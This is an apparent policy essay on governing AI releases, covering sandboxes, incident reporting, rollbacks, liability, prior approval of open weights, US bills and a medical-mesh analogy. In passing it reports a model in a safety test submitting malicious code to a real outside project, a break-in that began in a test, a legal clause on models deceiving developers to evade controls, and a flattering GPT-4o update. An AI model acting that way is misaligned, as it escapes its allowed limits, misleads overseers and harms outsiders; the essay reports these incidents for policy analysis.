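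A ten-year suspension of rules is hard to describe as a trial. By the end, the product may be in general use, and its makers will have had little reason to prepare for the rules to return. Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* calls the bill an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation.

The Center is a left-leaning think tank, but groups that favour lighter regulation have concerns too. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and smaller government, wants AI sandboxes in general to be separate for each sector, with narrower and shorter waivers and published selection criteria. It is partly worried about privilege, arguing that the government should change a bad rule for everybody and should not exempt a few chosen firms from a good one for a decade.

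### What researchers have measured

The best evidence on sandboxes is about fundraising. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) studied the UK financial sandbox, which admitted firms in successive groups, and compared firms that had entered with firms that had not yet entered. After entry, firms raised 15% more capital, and their probability of raising any rose by 50%. They also survived longer and obtained more patents. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found signs of benefits beyond the participating firms.

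These results show that sandboxes help firms, but the reason is unclear. Supervision may have reduced investors' uncertainty about the rules, or investors may have treated admission as an endorsement. The second explanation is more worrying, because a firm that ends its test early may lose the endorsement and, with it, its investors. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's terms, admission would then be a subsidy for continuing the test.

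None of these studies measured the harm that a sandbox prevented, which is Allen's main criticism. Funding and patents do not show whether customers were better off or regulators wrote better rules. Cornelli and colleagues caution that their results do not prove sandboxes benefit society overall.

The FCA's 2017 assessment has the same gap. About 90% of the firms that finished a test in the first group went on towards a wider launch, and around a third of those that tested substantially changed their business model before that launch. Some of those changes may have protected customers, but the FCA did not estimate how many people would have lost money without the tests. It took as a sign of success that every test followed the standard safeguards, but this measures compliance rather than harm.

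A clean record would not settle the question either. Suppose one new financial product in 50 causes serious harm. Among 41 tests, the chance of seeing no serious harm at all is

0.98⁴¹ ≈ 44%

even if the sandbox does nothing to prevent it. A better study would compare complaints and losses per thousand customers between firms that just got in and firms that just missed out. The FCA turned away 96 applicants in its first year, so it had a comparison group. It would have needed some way to follow the rejected firms, and many of them may never have launched.

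Allen cites a 2019 report, co-published by a UN office, for which almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed said they had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox needs. The report also found that regulators could settle most questions without a live test, often more cheaply through an office that answers firms' questions. An AI agency should probably try such an office first. If a company only wants to know which law applies, an adviser can tell it in a week, and the agency can keep its trial places for products whose effects appear only in use.

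Allen also doubts how much regulators learn from volunteers. Firms that already comply don't need a sandbox, and firms that think the law doesn't apply to them won't join one. The regulator then hears mostly from the firms it has admitted and may come to share their view of the risks. One remedy is to bar the case officer who helps a firm from deciding whether to stop its trial.

Allen is less persuasive when she extends her argument to the benefits of AI. She cites a model that couldn't count the letters in "strawberry" and a 2024 complaint that nobody had found good uses for generative AI, but models have improved greatly since then. Her point about sandboxes does not depend on those examples, because even a very useful product can harm people if a regulator suspends the rules that protect them.

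### When a developer runs the trial

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access scheme for Claude Mythos Preview, resembles a sandbox in that Anthropic limited who could use the model and could cut off a participant that misused it. However, no law required the company to agree a plan with a regulator.

The evidence on Glasswing is better in one respect than the evidence on financial sandboxes, because Mosk measured effects on security rather than fundraising. But the number of exploited flaws did not fall, so nobody has shown that this trial prevented harm either.

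Anthropic set Glasswing's entry test, cap and length without giving any outsider a say. A regulator would probably have chosen a different group, perhaps with some hospitals and small software projects. A regulator can still borrow from projects like Glasswing. It could offer a developer faster entry to the trial track if the developer lets the regulator choose some of the participants and see the results before they are public.

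### How a trial escapes its limits

The caps in financial sandboxes limit the number of customers. A similar cap may hardly limit how many people an AI agent affects, because the agent can affect people who never joined the trial. If 100 users each have an agent that emails 50 strangers a day, the agents reach up to 5,000 outsiders a day and send 900,000 emails in 180 days.

An agent can also do things that nobody running the trial intended. In July 2026, during a UK AI Security Institute test, an Anthropic model with internet access submitted malicious code to a real software project outside the test. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

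For agents, the plan should limit actions and access as well as the number of users. It can list the systems the agent may reach, cap its spending and its messages per hour, and use passwords that expire the day the trial ends. When a test needs the internet, the supervisors can often supply a copy of the relevant sites. If the test needs the real internet, the agency should treat it as a release that involves outsiders and require the developer's compensation fund to cover them. The FCA's standard protections would not be enough, because they apply to a firm's own customers.

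Trials can outlast their limits too. Allen describes research by another law professor, Doug Sarro, on Canadian sandboxes for crypto-asset trading platforms. Regulators kept using the special arrangements long after the platforms had nominally left the sandboxes. They tended to act on a risk only if it resembled one they knew from ordinary securities, or after customers had suffered enough harm to embarrass the regulators. A firm expiry date for the special arrangements would prevent the first problem. The regulators' slowness to act on unfamiliar risks is a reason for the monitoring team to include people who know the technology as well as the law.

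### Reporting incidents after release

A product that passes its trial can still cause harm later, and the regulator needs to know when it does. Which harms get reported depends on how "incident" is defined.

The OECD, in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), calls an event an AI incident if an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, and an AI hazard if it could plausibly do so. The duties in law are narrower. Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

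- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Because the reporting requirement uses the word "irreversible", a provider whose AI system shuts down a city's water supply for two days could argue that it need not report the disruption if engineers then restore the supply. Yet a trial-track regulator most wants to know about such cases, since somebody can still prevent the next one.

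California's law on the most advanced models, in force since January 2026, sets a higher threshold for what counts as a critical safety incident. A theft of weights or a loss of control counts only if it results in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and began in a test, so OpenAI could have argued that it didn't count.

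Both laws mostly require reports only after harm has occurred, so they leave out many near misses. The flattering version of GPT-4o would have been a serious incident under the EU definition only if it had led to something like serious harm to a user's health. A trial plan can go further and require a report whenever an alarm goes off, a safeguard fails or someone restores an earlier version, even if nobody was harmed.

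The EU Act generally allows up to 15 days for a report, with shorter limits for deaths and disrupted infrastructure. California also allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The faulty feature in the earlier example harmed 10 people a day, so it would harm another 150 if the company waited 15 days to act. Reports help identify patterns across companies, but they are too slow to stop a fault, so a company's duty to withdraw a faulty product has to apply as soon as it finds the fault.

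### Withdrawing a faulty product

OpenAI's rollback of the GPT-4o update in April 2025 is a good model of how to correct recoverable harm quickly. Late on the Sunday before the rollback began, the company changed the model's system prompt, which reduced much of the flattery. The full rollback took longer because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults.

A developer on the trial track should therefore prepare two measures, a partial one that works within an hour or so and a complete one that may take a day. It should rehearse both. The complete measure also requires a working copy of the earlier version, and computers to run it on, throughout the trial.

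The rollback did not undo what users had already done on the faulty version's advice. A withdrawal plan for a product that gives advice could therefore include a message to everyone who used the faulty version, plainly describing the fault and giving an address for complaints. Most users would ignore the message, but it takes little effort to send, and the few who had made a serious decision based on the advice might still have time to reverse it.

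### When liability fails

Liability is supposed to compensate victims and to deter carelessness, since firms know they may have to pay for the harm they cause. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell examined when it is a good deterrent. Liability usually has two advantages over regulation, which are that firms often know more about their risks than a regulator does and that courts have work to do only when harm occurs. Regulation has the advantage that it doesn't depend on a firm having enough money to pay for the harm it causes, or on anyone suing it successfully. Shavell concluded that society should generally use both.

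A company may have too little financial reason to prevent harm that would cost more than its assets. Suppose a company worth £100 million sells a product with a 1% chance of doing £2 billion of harm, and a £5 million safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would save society £10 million on average, so it is worth buying. But the company can lose at most £100 million, so the safeguard would save it only £500,000 on average, and the company will not buy it unless forced to.

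A company may escape a lawsuit because the harm is spread thinly, because it appears years later, or because nobody can trace the cause. AI makes the cause harder to trace. A rejected job applicant rarely knows whether a program or a person made the decision, and a company that built on someone else's model may blame the model's developer.

If victims can prove the cause in only one case in ten, the company pays for only a tenth of the harm. Courts could in principle make up for this by multiplying the damages by ten, but the larger damages would be more likely to exceed the company's assets.

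Koh and Sanguanmoo add an objection specific to new technologies. Courts can penalise a firm for a dangerous product only after the product has spread far enough to show that it is dangerous. Liability therefore comes too late if regulation is meant to prevent that spread.

These failures matter least during a trial, because the cap keeps the possible harm within what the developer can pay and the monitoring records help victims show what caused it. Liability is weaker after a general launch, when the cap is gone. As a condition of leaving the sandbox, an agency could require the developer to keep its decision records and hold enough money or insurance to cover claims.

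Insurance seems the natural way to guarantee payment, but policies may exclude AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

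One fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once, so an insurer may refuse to cover a general launch. It might still cover a trial with 10,000 users, where this is less of a concern. The agency should read the policy itself rather than accept a certificate that one exists. If the policy excludes AI, the developer can deposit money instead. In the money-transfer example, the deposit would be £5 million, the amount implied by the cap on customers.

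## Running prior approval for irreversible actions

Customers whose money went missing can be refunded from a deposit, but published model weights can't be retrieved, so on the approval track the agency has to find problems before the action is taken.

Drug regulators have long used prior approval. A drug company tests a molecule on animals and then on people, while the regulator follows the trials as they proceed. The company then submits a large file of results and may not sell the drug until the regulator approves it. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, argue that testing and the power to refuse reinforce each other. Companies run more tests than they otherwise would, and run them the way the regulator wants. They also behave well because they will need approval for later drugs, and the newest drugs earn the most.

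### Whether drug-style approval fits AI

Carpenter and Ezell name four ways frontier AI (the most advanced models) fits this system badly: the product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain, risk can spread, and many parties help build and use a model. Some of these problems shrink if approval covers only open-weight release.

Published weights are much easier to define as a product than a hosted model, which may change every few weeks. They are a fixed file, just as a molecule stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy. The agency can record the file's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Retrained copies are still a difficulty, because a rule that everyone who alters a model needs approval would cover even a hobbyist who uploads a version that writes better poetry. The agency could instead test and approve a model together with anything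 people could make from it using a stated amount of retraining.

The number of parties matters less too. At the moment of publication, one developer usually holds the weights and can be made to apply.

Prior approval still leaves deep uncertainty about AI risks. Drug regulators mostly know which harms to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and researchers can measure the damage well. Drug trials also produce enough side effects to analyze with ordinary statistics. Nobody has a comparable list of what could go wrong with a powerful AI model, and catastrophes are too rare to analyze this way. Open release makes this worse because an agency that approves open weights can do nothing equivalent to what a drug regulator can do after approval, such as ordering more trials, changing the label or taking the drug off the market.

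The risk from a released model is also harder to measure in a trial because it can spread beyond the user. A drug mostly harms the person who takes it, so a trial on patients measures most of the danger. But someone who downloads a model can use it against people who have never heard of it, and can give copies to others. This spread is a large part of the reason for requiring approval in the first place.

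Regulators also need to be able to detect anyone who skips approval. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug companies can hardly hide a new product, partly because insurers pay only for listed ones. A company can hide its internal use of an AI model but not a public download. Carpenter and Ezell also tentatively suggest that approval may work best in industries with a few large firms. Few companies publish the weights of highly capable models, but several of the leading ones are Chinese, and an American agency can't make them apply for approval.

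### What triggers an application

A law can require approval for a type of model or for a type of action. A model-based trigger, such as a compute threshold, lets developers know early whether they will need approval, but it also covers hosted launches that they could reverse. An action-based trigger avoids this problem if the law defines the action well.

A draft statute by Dean Ball has a useful term, "distribution mode", that distinguishes between publishing the weights alone, publishing them with the code and training data, hosting the model, and putting it on people's devices. Models on devices are hard to classify by reversibility because a phone maker can replace a model with an update, but an owner who has already extracted the weights keeps them. The agency could treat a model on a phone as an open-weight release unless the maker shows that extraction is difficult.

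The definition also has to cover private sharing. The U.S. House of Representatives' July bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), excludes giving a model to someone mainly to develop or evaluate it. The exclusion makes sense for a secure laboratory, but a developer could label 5,000 downloaders as evaluators. A cap on the number of recipients would close this gap.

A compute threshold is a weak filter for open-weight models, so every planned release could go through a short capability test. Only models that come close to the best open ones would need a full application.

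### What the applicant brings

Either the developer or the agency can run the main tests. Drug companies run their own trials under the regulator's rules, so the company that hopes to profit bears the expense. According to Carpenter and Ezell, these trials account for most of the cost of drug approval, far more than the agency's decision. An agency that does its own testing can trust the results more, but it needs the staff and hardware. The developer could run the broad set of tests while the agency's evaluators repeat the few that will determine approval.

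An American drug company has to register a drug with the regulator before studying it in people, which makes a failed trial hard to hide. An AI developer can run a test in private as often as it likes and submit the best result. Suppose a dangerous model fails a test 60% of the time. Over five independent runs, the chance that it passes at least once is

1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%

The agency could therefore require developers to register each test in advance and report every result. An application to publish weights would then contain:

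- the fingerprint of the exact file;
- registered test results, including results from versions that outsiders retrained by methods of their own choice;
- a comparison with the newest open model and with the best one from a year earlier;
- a plan for giving defenders access before publication.

### Who has to prove what

If the developer bears the burden of proof, the agency must refuse an unclear case. The argument for this rule is that the developer has the evidence and nobody can undo a mistaken clearance. If the agency bears the burden, it must allow publication in an unclear case. The argument for that rule is that no developer can prove the absence of every danger, so an agency without the burden could refuse anything by asking for one more test. A compromise is to make the developer submit a complete set of evidence and then make the agency justify a refusal.

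The standard of proof can matter more than who bears the burden. In the two-period example, waiting is better at any risk above 5%. If the agency has to prove that a model is probably dangerous, it can refuse only when the risk is above 50%. A release with a 40% risk would go ahead, even though it is 70 units worse than waiting. The law can fix this by requiring the agency to prove only that the risk is probably above 5%.

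The law must also specify what the agency should compare the risk with. Under the July FRONTIER Act, private evaluators would assess whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This test resembles the shortcut that Claude Henry criticised in 1974, and the release with a 7% risk in the two-period example would pass it, although waiting is better. That mistake is tolerable for a hosted model, but for weights the agency should compare publishing now with deciding later.

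### Deadlines and silence

The agency needs a deadline, because otherwise it could refuse a release by never deciding, but the deadline has to leave enough time to finish the tests. Moonshot allowed eleven days, which was too few for outsiders to retrain Kimi K3, and SecureBio needed two months to review Anthropic's report. About 90 days therefore seems reasonable for a capable model. The clock should start once the application is complete and pause while the developer is answering questions, so that a slow reply doesn't use up the agency's time.

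The law must also say what happens if the agency misses the deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a framework that makes evaluation by CAISI mandatory before release. Under the framework, developers could go ahead if CAISI didn't finish in time, and CAISI couldn't block a release even if it did. The Institute objects that the requirement would have force only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

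Suppose developers submit 50 applications a year and the agency can finish 40. If silence counts as approval, the other 10 go ahead unexamined. A review that catches 90% of dangerous models would then stop only 72% of them, assuming dangerous models are as likely as safe ones to be among the 40 reviewed. Developers could lower that share by all applying at once.

For an irreversible action, treating silence as refusal is the better default, because the agency can still approve an application late but can't recall a published model. However, this rule delays ten developers through no fault of their own, and it lets a government hostile to open models block them by not staffing the agency. To put pressure on the agency, the law could require overdue applications to go automatically to the appeals panel, which would have 30 days to decide while the weights stay private. The agency would also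 have to refund the fee.

### Conditions and appeals

An agency that can only say yes or no has to refuse a model with one dangerous skill, even if the developer could remove that skill. Allowing the agency to approve models with conditions therefore reduces false blocks. The danger is that the agency approves a doubtful model because the developer has made some promises.

Conditions on open weights protect people mainly if the developer meets them before publishing, whereas many conditions on drugs apply after approval. The developer could give defenders two months of access to the model, publish smaller versions first, or show that a safeguard survives retraining. The agency shouldn't approve a model because of a promise that somebody could break once the weights are out.

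Both refusals and approvals need to be open to appeal. A developer that wins an appeal against a refusal has lost some time, but an appeal against an approval is pointless once the developer has published. The agency could therefore require a gap of, say, 14 days between approval and publication, during which outsiders may object. Competitors would be tempted to object just to delay one another, so the agency should require new test results with each objection.

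### The American system without a licensing law

The US government has come close to prior approval without passing a law to require it. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 called for a voluntary framework for the most capable models and stated that the relevant section did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the company had to remove them from public access until July 1.

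On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told officials who the partners were. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though no single step does.

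That seems right, at least for the largest American developers, and it is licensing without most of the usual procedure. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Two months later, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it. A developer that doesn't know the standard can't gather evidence to meet it, and a court will struggle to review a decision made under secret rules.

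The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. But it worries about favouritism, because a president could hold back one company's model and let a competitor's through without outsiders knowing why. The government was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate attempt to label the company a supply-chain risk, so outsiders had some reason to wonder whether the June order was about safety.

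The government had also intervened where mistakes were easiest to correct. Anthropic could take its hosted models down and restore them 19 days later. American open-weight models, which no order could recall once published, were exempt from the testing guidelines. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The obvious chokepoint is the developer, before it publishes the weights.

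### Four American drafts

Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI by early December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Anthropic had also circulated its own draft, which leaked in October. The table uses the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which has since been revised.

| Draft | Trigger | Evaluator | Power to block | Open weights | Internal use |
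|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Training above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for larger companies | Licensed private organisations, for the largest developers | Commerce Secretary, if catastrophic risk is imminent | Publication can require a new public report | Emergency orders can restrict it |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | Independent organisations | No release without approval | No special rule reported | No rule reported |
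| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Internal or external deployment | Government staff inside the company | Commerce Secretary, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous | No special rule reported | Tests come first; the government may limit the pace of progress |
| Anthropic's draft | Periodic evaluation of a company and its models | Evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court, if Commerce asks and the risk is imminent | No special rule reported | A block can cover use as well as release |

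The four sort mainly by the size of the model or the company and by how bad the harm could be, and none uses reversibility as its test. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both set the harm threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

The July FRONTIER Act comes closest in its wording. It lists releasing model weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for a new risk assessment. The developer would then have to publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks. But Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says the report is due "before or when" the developer deploys the modified model, so a company could publish the report and the weights at the same time.

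The bill's blocking power is also poorly suited to weights because it applies only when a catastrophic risk is imminent. Someone who downloads a model might need a year to make a weapon with it, so the danger may not look imminent on the day before publication. By the time it does, an order to the developer is useless. Imminence is a better standard for hosted models, where the government can wait until the danger is close.

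The rest of the procedure is more careful than the one the administration has used. According to Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary can renew a final order only by making a new finding. Holding back a release for six months would take a provisional order, a final order and one renewal. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary bears the burden of proof, and can then go to court. This procedure would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model for imminent catastrophic risk, which would probably have ruled out using export controls for that purpose.

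The bill also makes it harder for a developer to justify a release by arguing that a competitor's open model is just as dangerous. Information doesn't count towards catastrophic risk if people can find it elsewhere, but the U.S. House of Representatives text requires a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). However, another clause covers only weapons assistance that is "not publicly available", and a developer could argue that whatever an open model offers is public.

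The bill has two larger gaps. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending would need a private evaluator, so a smaller company could publish a very capable model without one. And officials could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even as training becomes more efficient.

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on December 3, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. It is the closest of the four to an approval track, but it would apply whether or not the developer could withdraw the model. A hosted chatbot and downloadable weights would face the same requirement, although the chatbot could often start with a supervised trial.

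Under the SAFE AI Act draft, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators would test a model before internal or external deployment, the model would have to meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Publishing weights would presumably count as external deployment, so a developer would have to go through a review that could end in a veto. Critics claim that the draft would require permission to publish weights, but on this account that is an overstatement, because Hashim and colleagues describe a full licensing requirement only in the MONITOR Act. The difference between a licence and a veto would matter most when the government didn't act, because a developer that needs a licence has to wait, while one that faces only a veto may not have to.

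The SAFE draft goes furthest on internal use. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's capabilities grow and require human oversight, which could effectively ban fully automated AI research. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If open models continue to trail closed ones in hacking ability by the current lag, people would be able to download the equivalent of today's best closed models long before then. Rep. Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, reserves the emergency power for "a serious and immediate danger" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). This wording raises the same problem as imminence in the FRONTIER Act.

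Anthropic's draft makes it hardest to block a model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that companies may pay their evaluators as long as payment doesn't depend on the results, and that evaluators must report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. To block the model, the Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would also be required to weigh the harm of blocking a model, but not the harm of allowing it.

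The case for going to court first is reasonable. Anthropic had just lost two models to an order it had little chance to contest, and an independent judge would make that kind of order harder to abuse. For a hosted model, going to court first would add some weeks of exposure if the court agreed with the government. With open weights, the developer could publish before the judge ruled, so a court-first scheme needs an automatic hold from the day Commerce files its petition. Anthropic called the proposals sensible, but after the criticism it said it would revise the clause that overrides state laws.

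Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, comes closer to a reversibility test than any of these. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). That would make the recall part of the test a legal duty. Developers could not meet this duty for downloaded copies of their weights, so if it applied to those copies, the bill would ban the most powerful open releases, with no approval process in which a developer could show that a particular model was safe.

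### China's draft export controls

China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on October 16, 2026. As AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports.

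The draft regulates hosted access lightly, which fits a test of reversibility. The exemption for public technology also makes sense, since a licence can't make it private again. But the draft departs from that test by simplifying licensing for open-source exports, which nobody can recall once they are released. Preventing misuse is only one of the draft's aims, and a government that wants foreign developers to build on Chinese models has good reason to keep publication easy.

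### Prior restraint on publishing weights

In the United States, requiring approval for publication also raises a constitutional problem. Courts presume that prior restraints, which are orders or licensing rules that stop speech before it happens, violate the First Amendment. They generally prefer to punish unlawful speech afterwards, but after-the-fact correction fails for irreversible actions.

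In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The judge reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but wrongly letting it publish might contribute to a nuclear war. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper had printed similar information. So a judge may agree to block publication because the harm would be irreversible, but the restraint makes sense only until someone else publishes the information.

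Nobody knows yet whether model weights count as speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that they mostly don't. Some courts protected source code in the encryption cases of the 1990s because programmers use it to express ideas to one another. Weights, however, work mainly as instructions for a machine. The distinction is persuasive for a file of numbers that no human can read. Others think courts should apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, to rules aimed at language models, which developers train on human speech.

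The usual model for the protections that Vagle wants in any licensing scheme is *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case in which the Supreme Court limited how states could license films. For model weights, the safeguards would be:

1. clear standards for approving or refusing a release;
2. a prompt decision;
3. access to a court;
4. a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

The first three are worth having even if weights turn out not to be speech, because they also protect developers from delay and favouritism. The fourth conflicts with the Wingspread idea that the developer should prove safety. Splitting the burden would help. The developer would have to supply the evidence, much as a film distributor had to submit the film, and the government would have to show that the evidence justified a refusal.

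The government's burden of proof would depend on how courts classify model weights. If courts treat them as ordinary goods, Congress could probably let the agency refuse any release with a risk above 5%. If courts treat them as fully protected speech, the government might have to prove an imminent threat to national security, which it could rarely do for a model whose misuse would take months to prepare. Prior approval would then stop very few releases, and the agency would have to rely more on voluntary delays and early access for defenders.

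The First Amendment protects research papers as speech, while its protection of model weights is less clear. Requiring approval to publish a dangerous training method would therefore meet a stronger legal objection than requiring approval to release weights, even though neither can be taken back. An American agency could offer researchers a confidential review before publication, but in most cases it probably couldn't make them wait for the result.

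## Risks other fields classed too low

An agency can run its approval track well and still miss a dangerous action if someone put the action on the wrong track or exempted it years earlier. American regulators wrongly cleared a surgical implant, an airliner and a family of industrial chemicals in this way. The rules they followed were not obviously foolish, because each spared them from reviewing many things, most of them harmless.

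### Vaginal mesh and the 510(k) route

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, are low-risk and usually need no formal testing. Class II devices, such as powered wheelchairs, carry moderate risk. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, carry high risk and need premarket approval, which requires a clinical trial.

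A new device goes into class III, the strictest class, by default. Nearly every maker avoids this through 510(k) clearance, by showing, often with laboratory tests alone, that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an older one that doesn't need premarket approval. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, counted an average of 2,825 clearances a year between 2008 and 2017, against 31 premarket approvals.

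Surgeons had repaired hernias with mesh since the 1950s. In the 1990s they began inserting it through the vagina to treat pelvic organ prolapse, in which weakened tissue lets the bladder, womb or bowel bulge into the vagina. Manufacturers then designed mesh for that operation, and in 2002 the FDA cleared the first such product as a class II device.

*Recent advances in pelvic floor repair* traces the precedents for such products back to the ProteGen sling, an implant for incontinence. ProteGen had itself relied on Mersilene, a hernia mesh that nobody had tested in the pelvic floor. ProteGen left the market in 1999 after complications rose, as *Global Convergence on the Bioethics of Surgical Implants* also describes, but manufacturers could still use it as a precedent. FDA cleared at least 61 devices on the basis of those two products. None had clinical trial evidence at the time, and randomised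 trials typically appeared about five years later.

The FDA classed surgical mesh too low because it mostly compared materials and strength, while much of the danger came from where surgeons put the mesh. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* adds that an unnoticed flaw in one device can pass to many later ones. Small differences can also build up from one device to the next. If each new mesh can be 10% stiffer than the one before and still count as equivalent, the tenth successor can be about 2.6 times as stiff as the original (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6).

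Doctors and patients reported complications from vaginal mesh, and in October 2008 FDA warned surgeons about them but called the serious ones rare. FDA's *Urogynecologic Surgical Mesh* (2011) reversed that statement. Over three years the agency had received 1,503 reports of injuries, deaths and malfunctions involving mesh for prolapse, more than five times as many as in the previous three years. Across 110 studies, the mesh eroded through the vaginal wall within a year in about 10% of women. According to industry estimates that FDA cites, about 75,000 American women received vaginal mesh for prolapse in 2010. At that rate, about 7,500 of them would have had an erosion within a year.

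Correction took more than four years. An expert panel recommended class III in September 2011, and FDA began ordering manufacturers to run safety studies the following January. Manufacturers responded to about two thirds of those orders by taking the product off the market instead. FDA proposed class III in May 2014 and adopted it in January 2016.

The mesh stayed on sale even after FDA reclassified it. About 50 people and groups had asked for a ban, a recall or a suspension. FDA's *Obstetrical and Gynecological Devices; Reclassification of Surgical Mesh* (2016) explains that a ban requires a finding of unreasonable and substantial risk, and a mandatory recall requires a reasonable probability of serious harm. FDA thought it had too little evidence for either. Much of that evidence was missing because the 510(k) route had let the mesh onto the market without it, and this lack of evidence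 then helped keep the mesh on sale. The new class mattered mainly because it made manufacturers show that the mesh was safe and effective.

They failed to do so. In April 2019 FDA ordered the last two, Boston Scientific and Coloplast, to stop selling the mesh immediately. According to the American Hospital Association (2019), FDA had wanted evidence that the mesh worked better than surgery without it. Boston Scientific (2019) objected that the order would severely limit women's treatment options. But the order did not cover mesh for incontinence or mesh that surgeons insert through the abdomen, according to ACOG (2025), the American obstetricians' professional body.

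Later results supported the decision. The FDA reported that in Coloplast's follow-up study, women with mesh did about as well after 36 months as women who had surgery without it, but that the mesh carried additional risks. The error was letting tens of thousands of women a year have a permanent implant before anyone had properly compared it with stitches.

The 2019 order stopped sales 17 years after the first clearance, but it could not undo the implants patients already had. Tissue grows through the mesh, so removing it may take several operations and may never be complete. Some women stay in pain even after removal.

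### What recall figures show about the two routes

Mesh is only one product, and a defender of the 510(k) route could fairly ask how typical it is. Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about this from recall figures.

The evidence against FDA's 510(k) clearance process is conflicting. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* reports that 80 of the 113 most serious recalls between 2005 and 2009 involved devices cleared through 510(k). *Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices* describes a comparison of products from the 20 companies with the most recalls, in which cleared devices were 11.5 times as likely to be recalled as approved ones. However, Dubin and colleagues found nearly the opposite.

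| Comparison | Cleared devices (510(k)) | Share recalled | Approved devices | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 companies, recalls 2002–2012 | 8,202 | 17.8% | 7,789 | 1.6% |
| Dubin and colleagues, devices from 2008–2017 | 28,246 | 10.7% | 310 | 27.1% |

The gap probably comes from how each study counted devices. When a manufacturer changes an approved device, it files a supplement to the original approval. Dubin and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers counted each supplement as a new device, which would make approved devices look more numerous and safer. They count only the original devices and adjust for time on the market. They found that approved devices had 2.7 times the recall rate of cleared ones, and 7.3 times the rate of the most serious recalls.

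Their method of counting is better, but the result doesn't vindicate the 510(k) route. Approved devices are the riskiest to begin with, so a higher recall rate is expected. Judging the route requires knowing how many faults a clinical trial would have caught in devices that never had one, and recall counts don't show this. They also miss some failures. FDA declined to order a recall of prolapse mesh even in 2016, so one of the best-known mistaken clearances barely appears in the counts.

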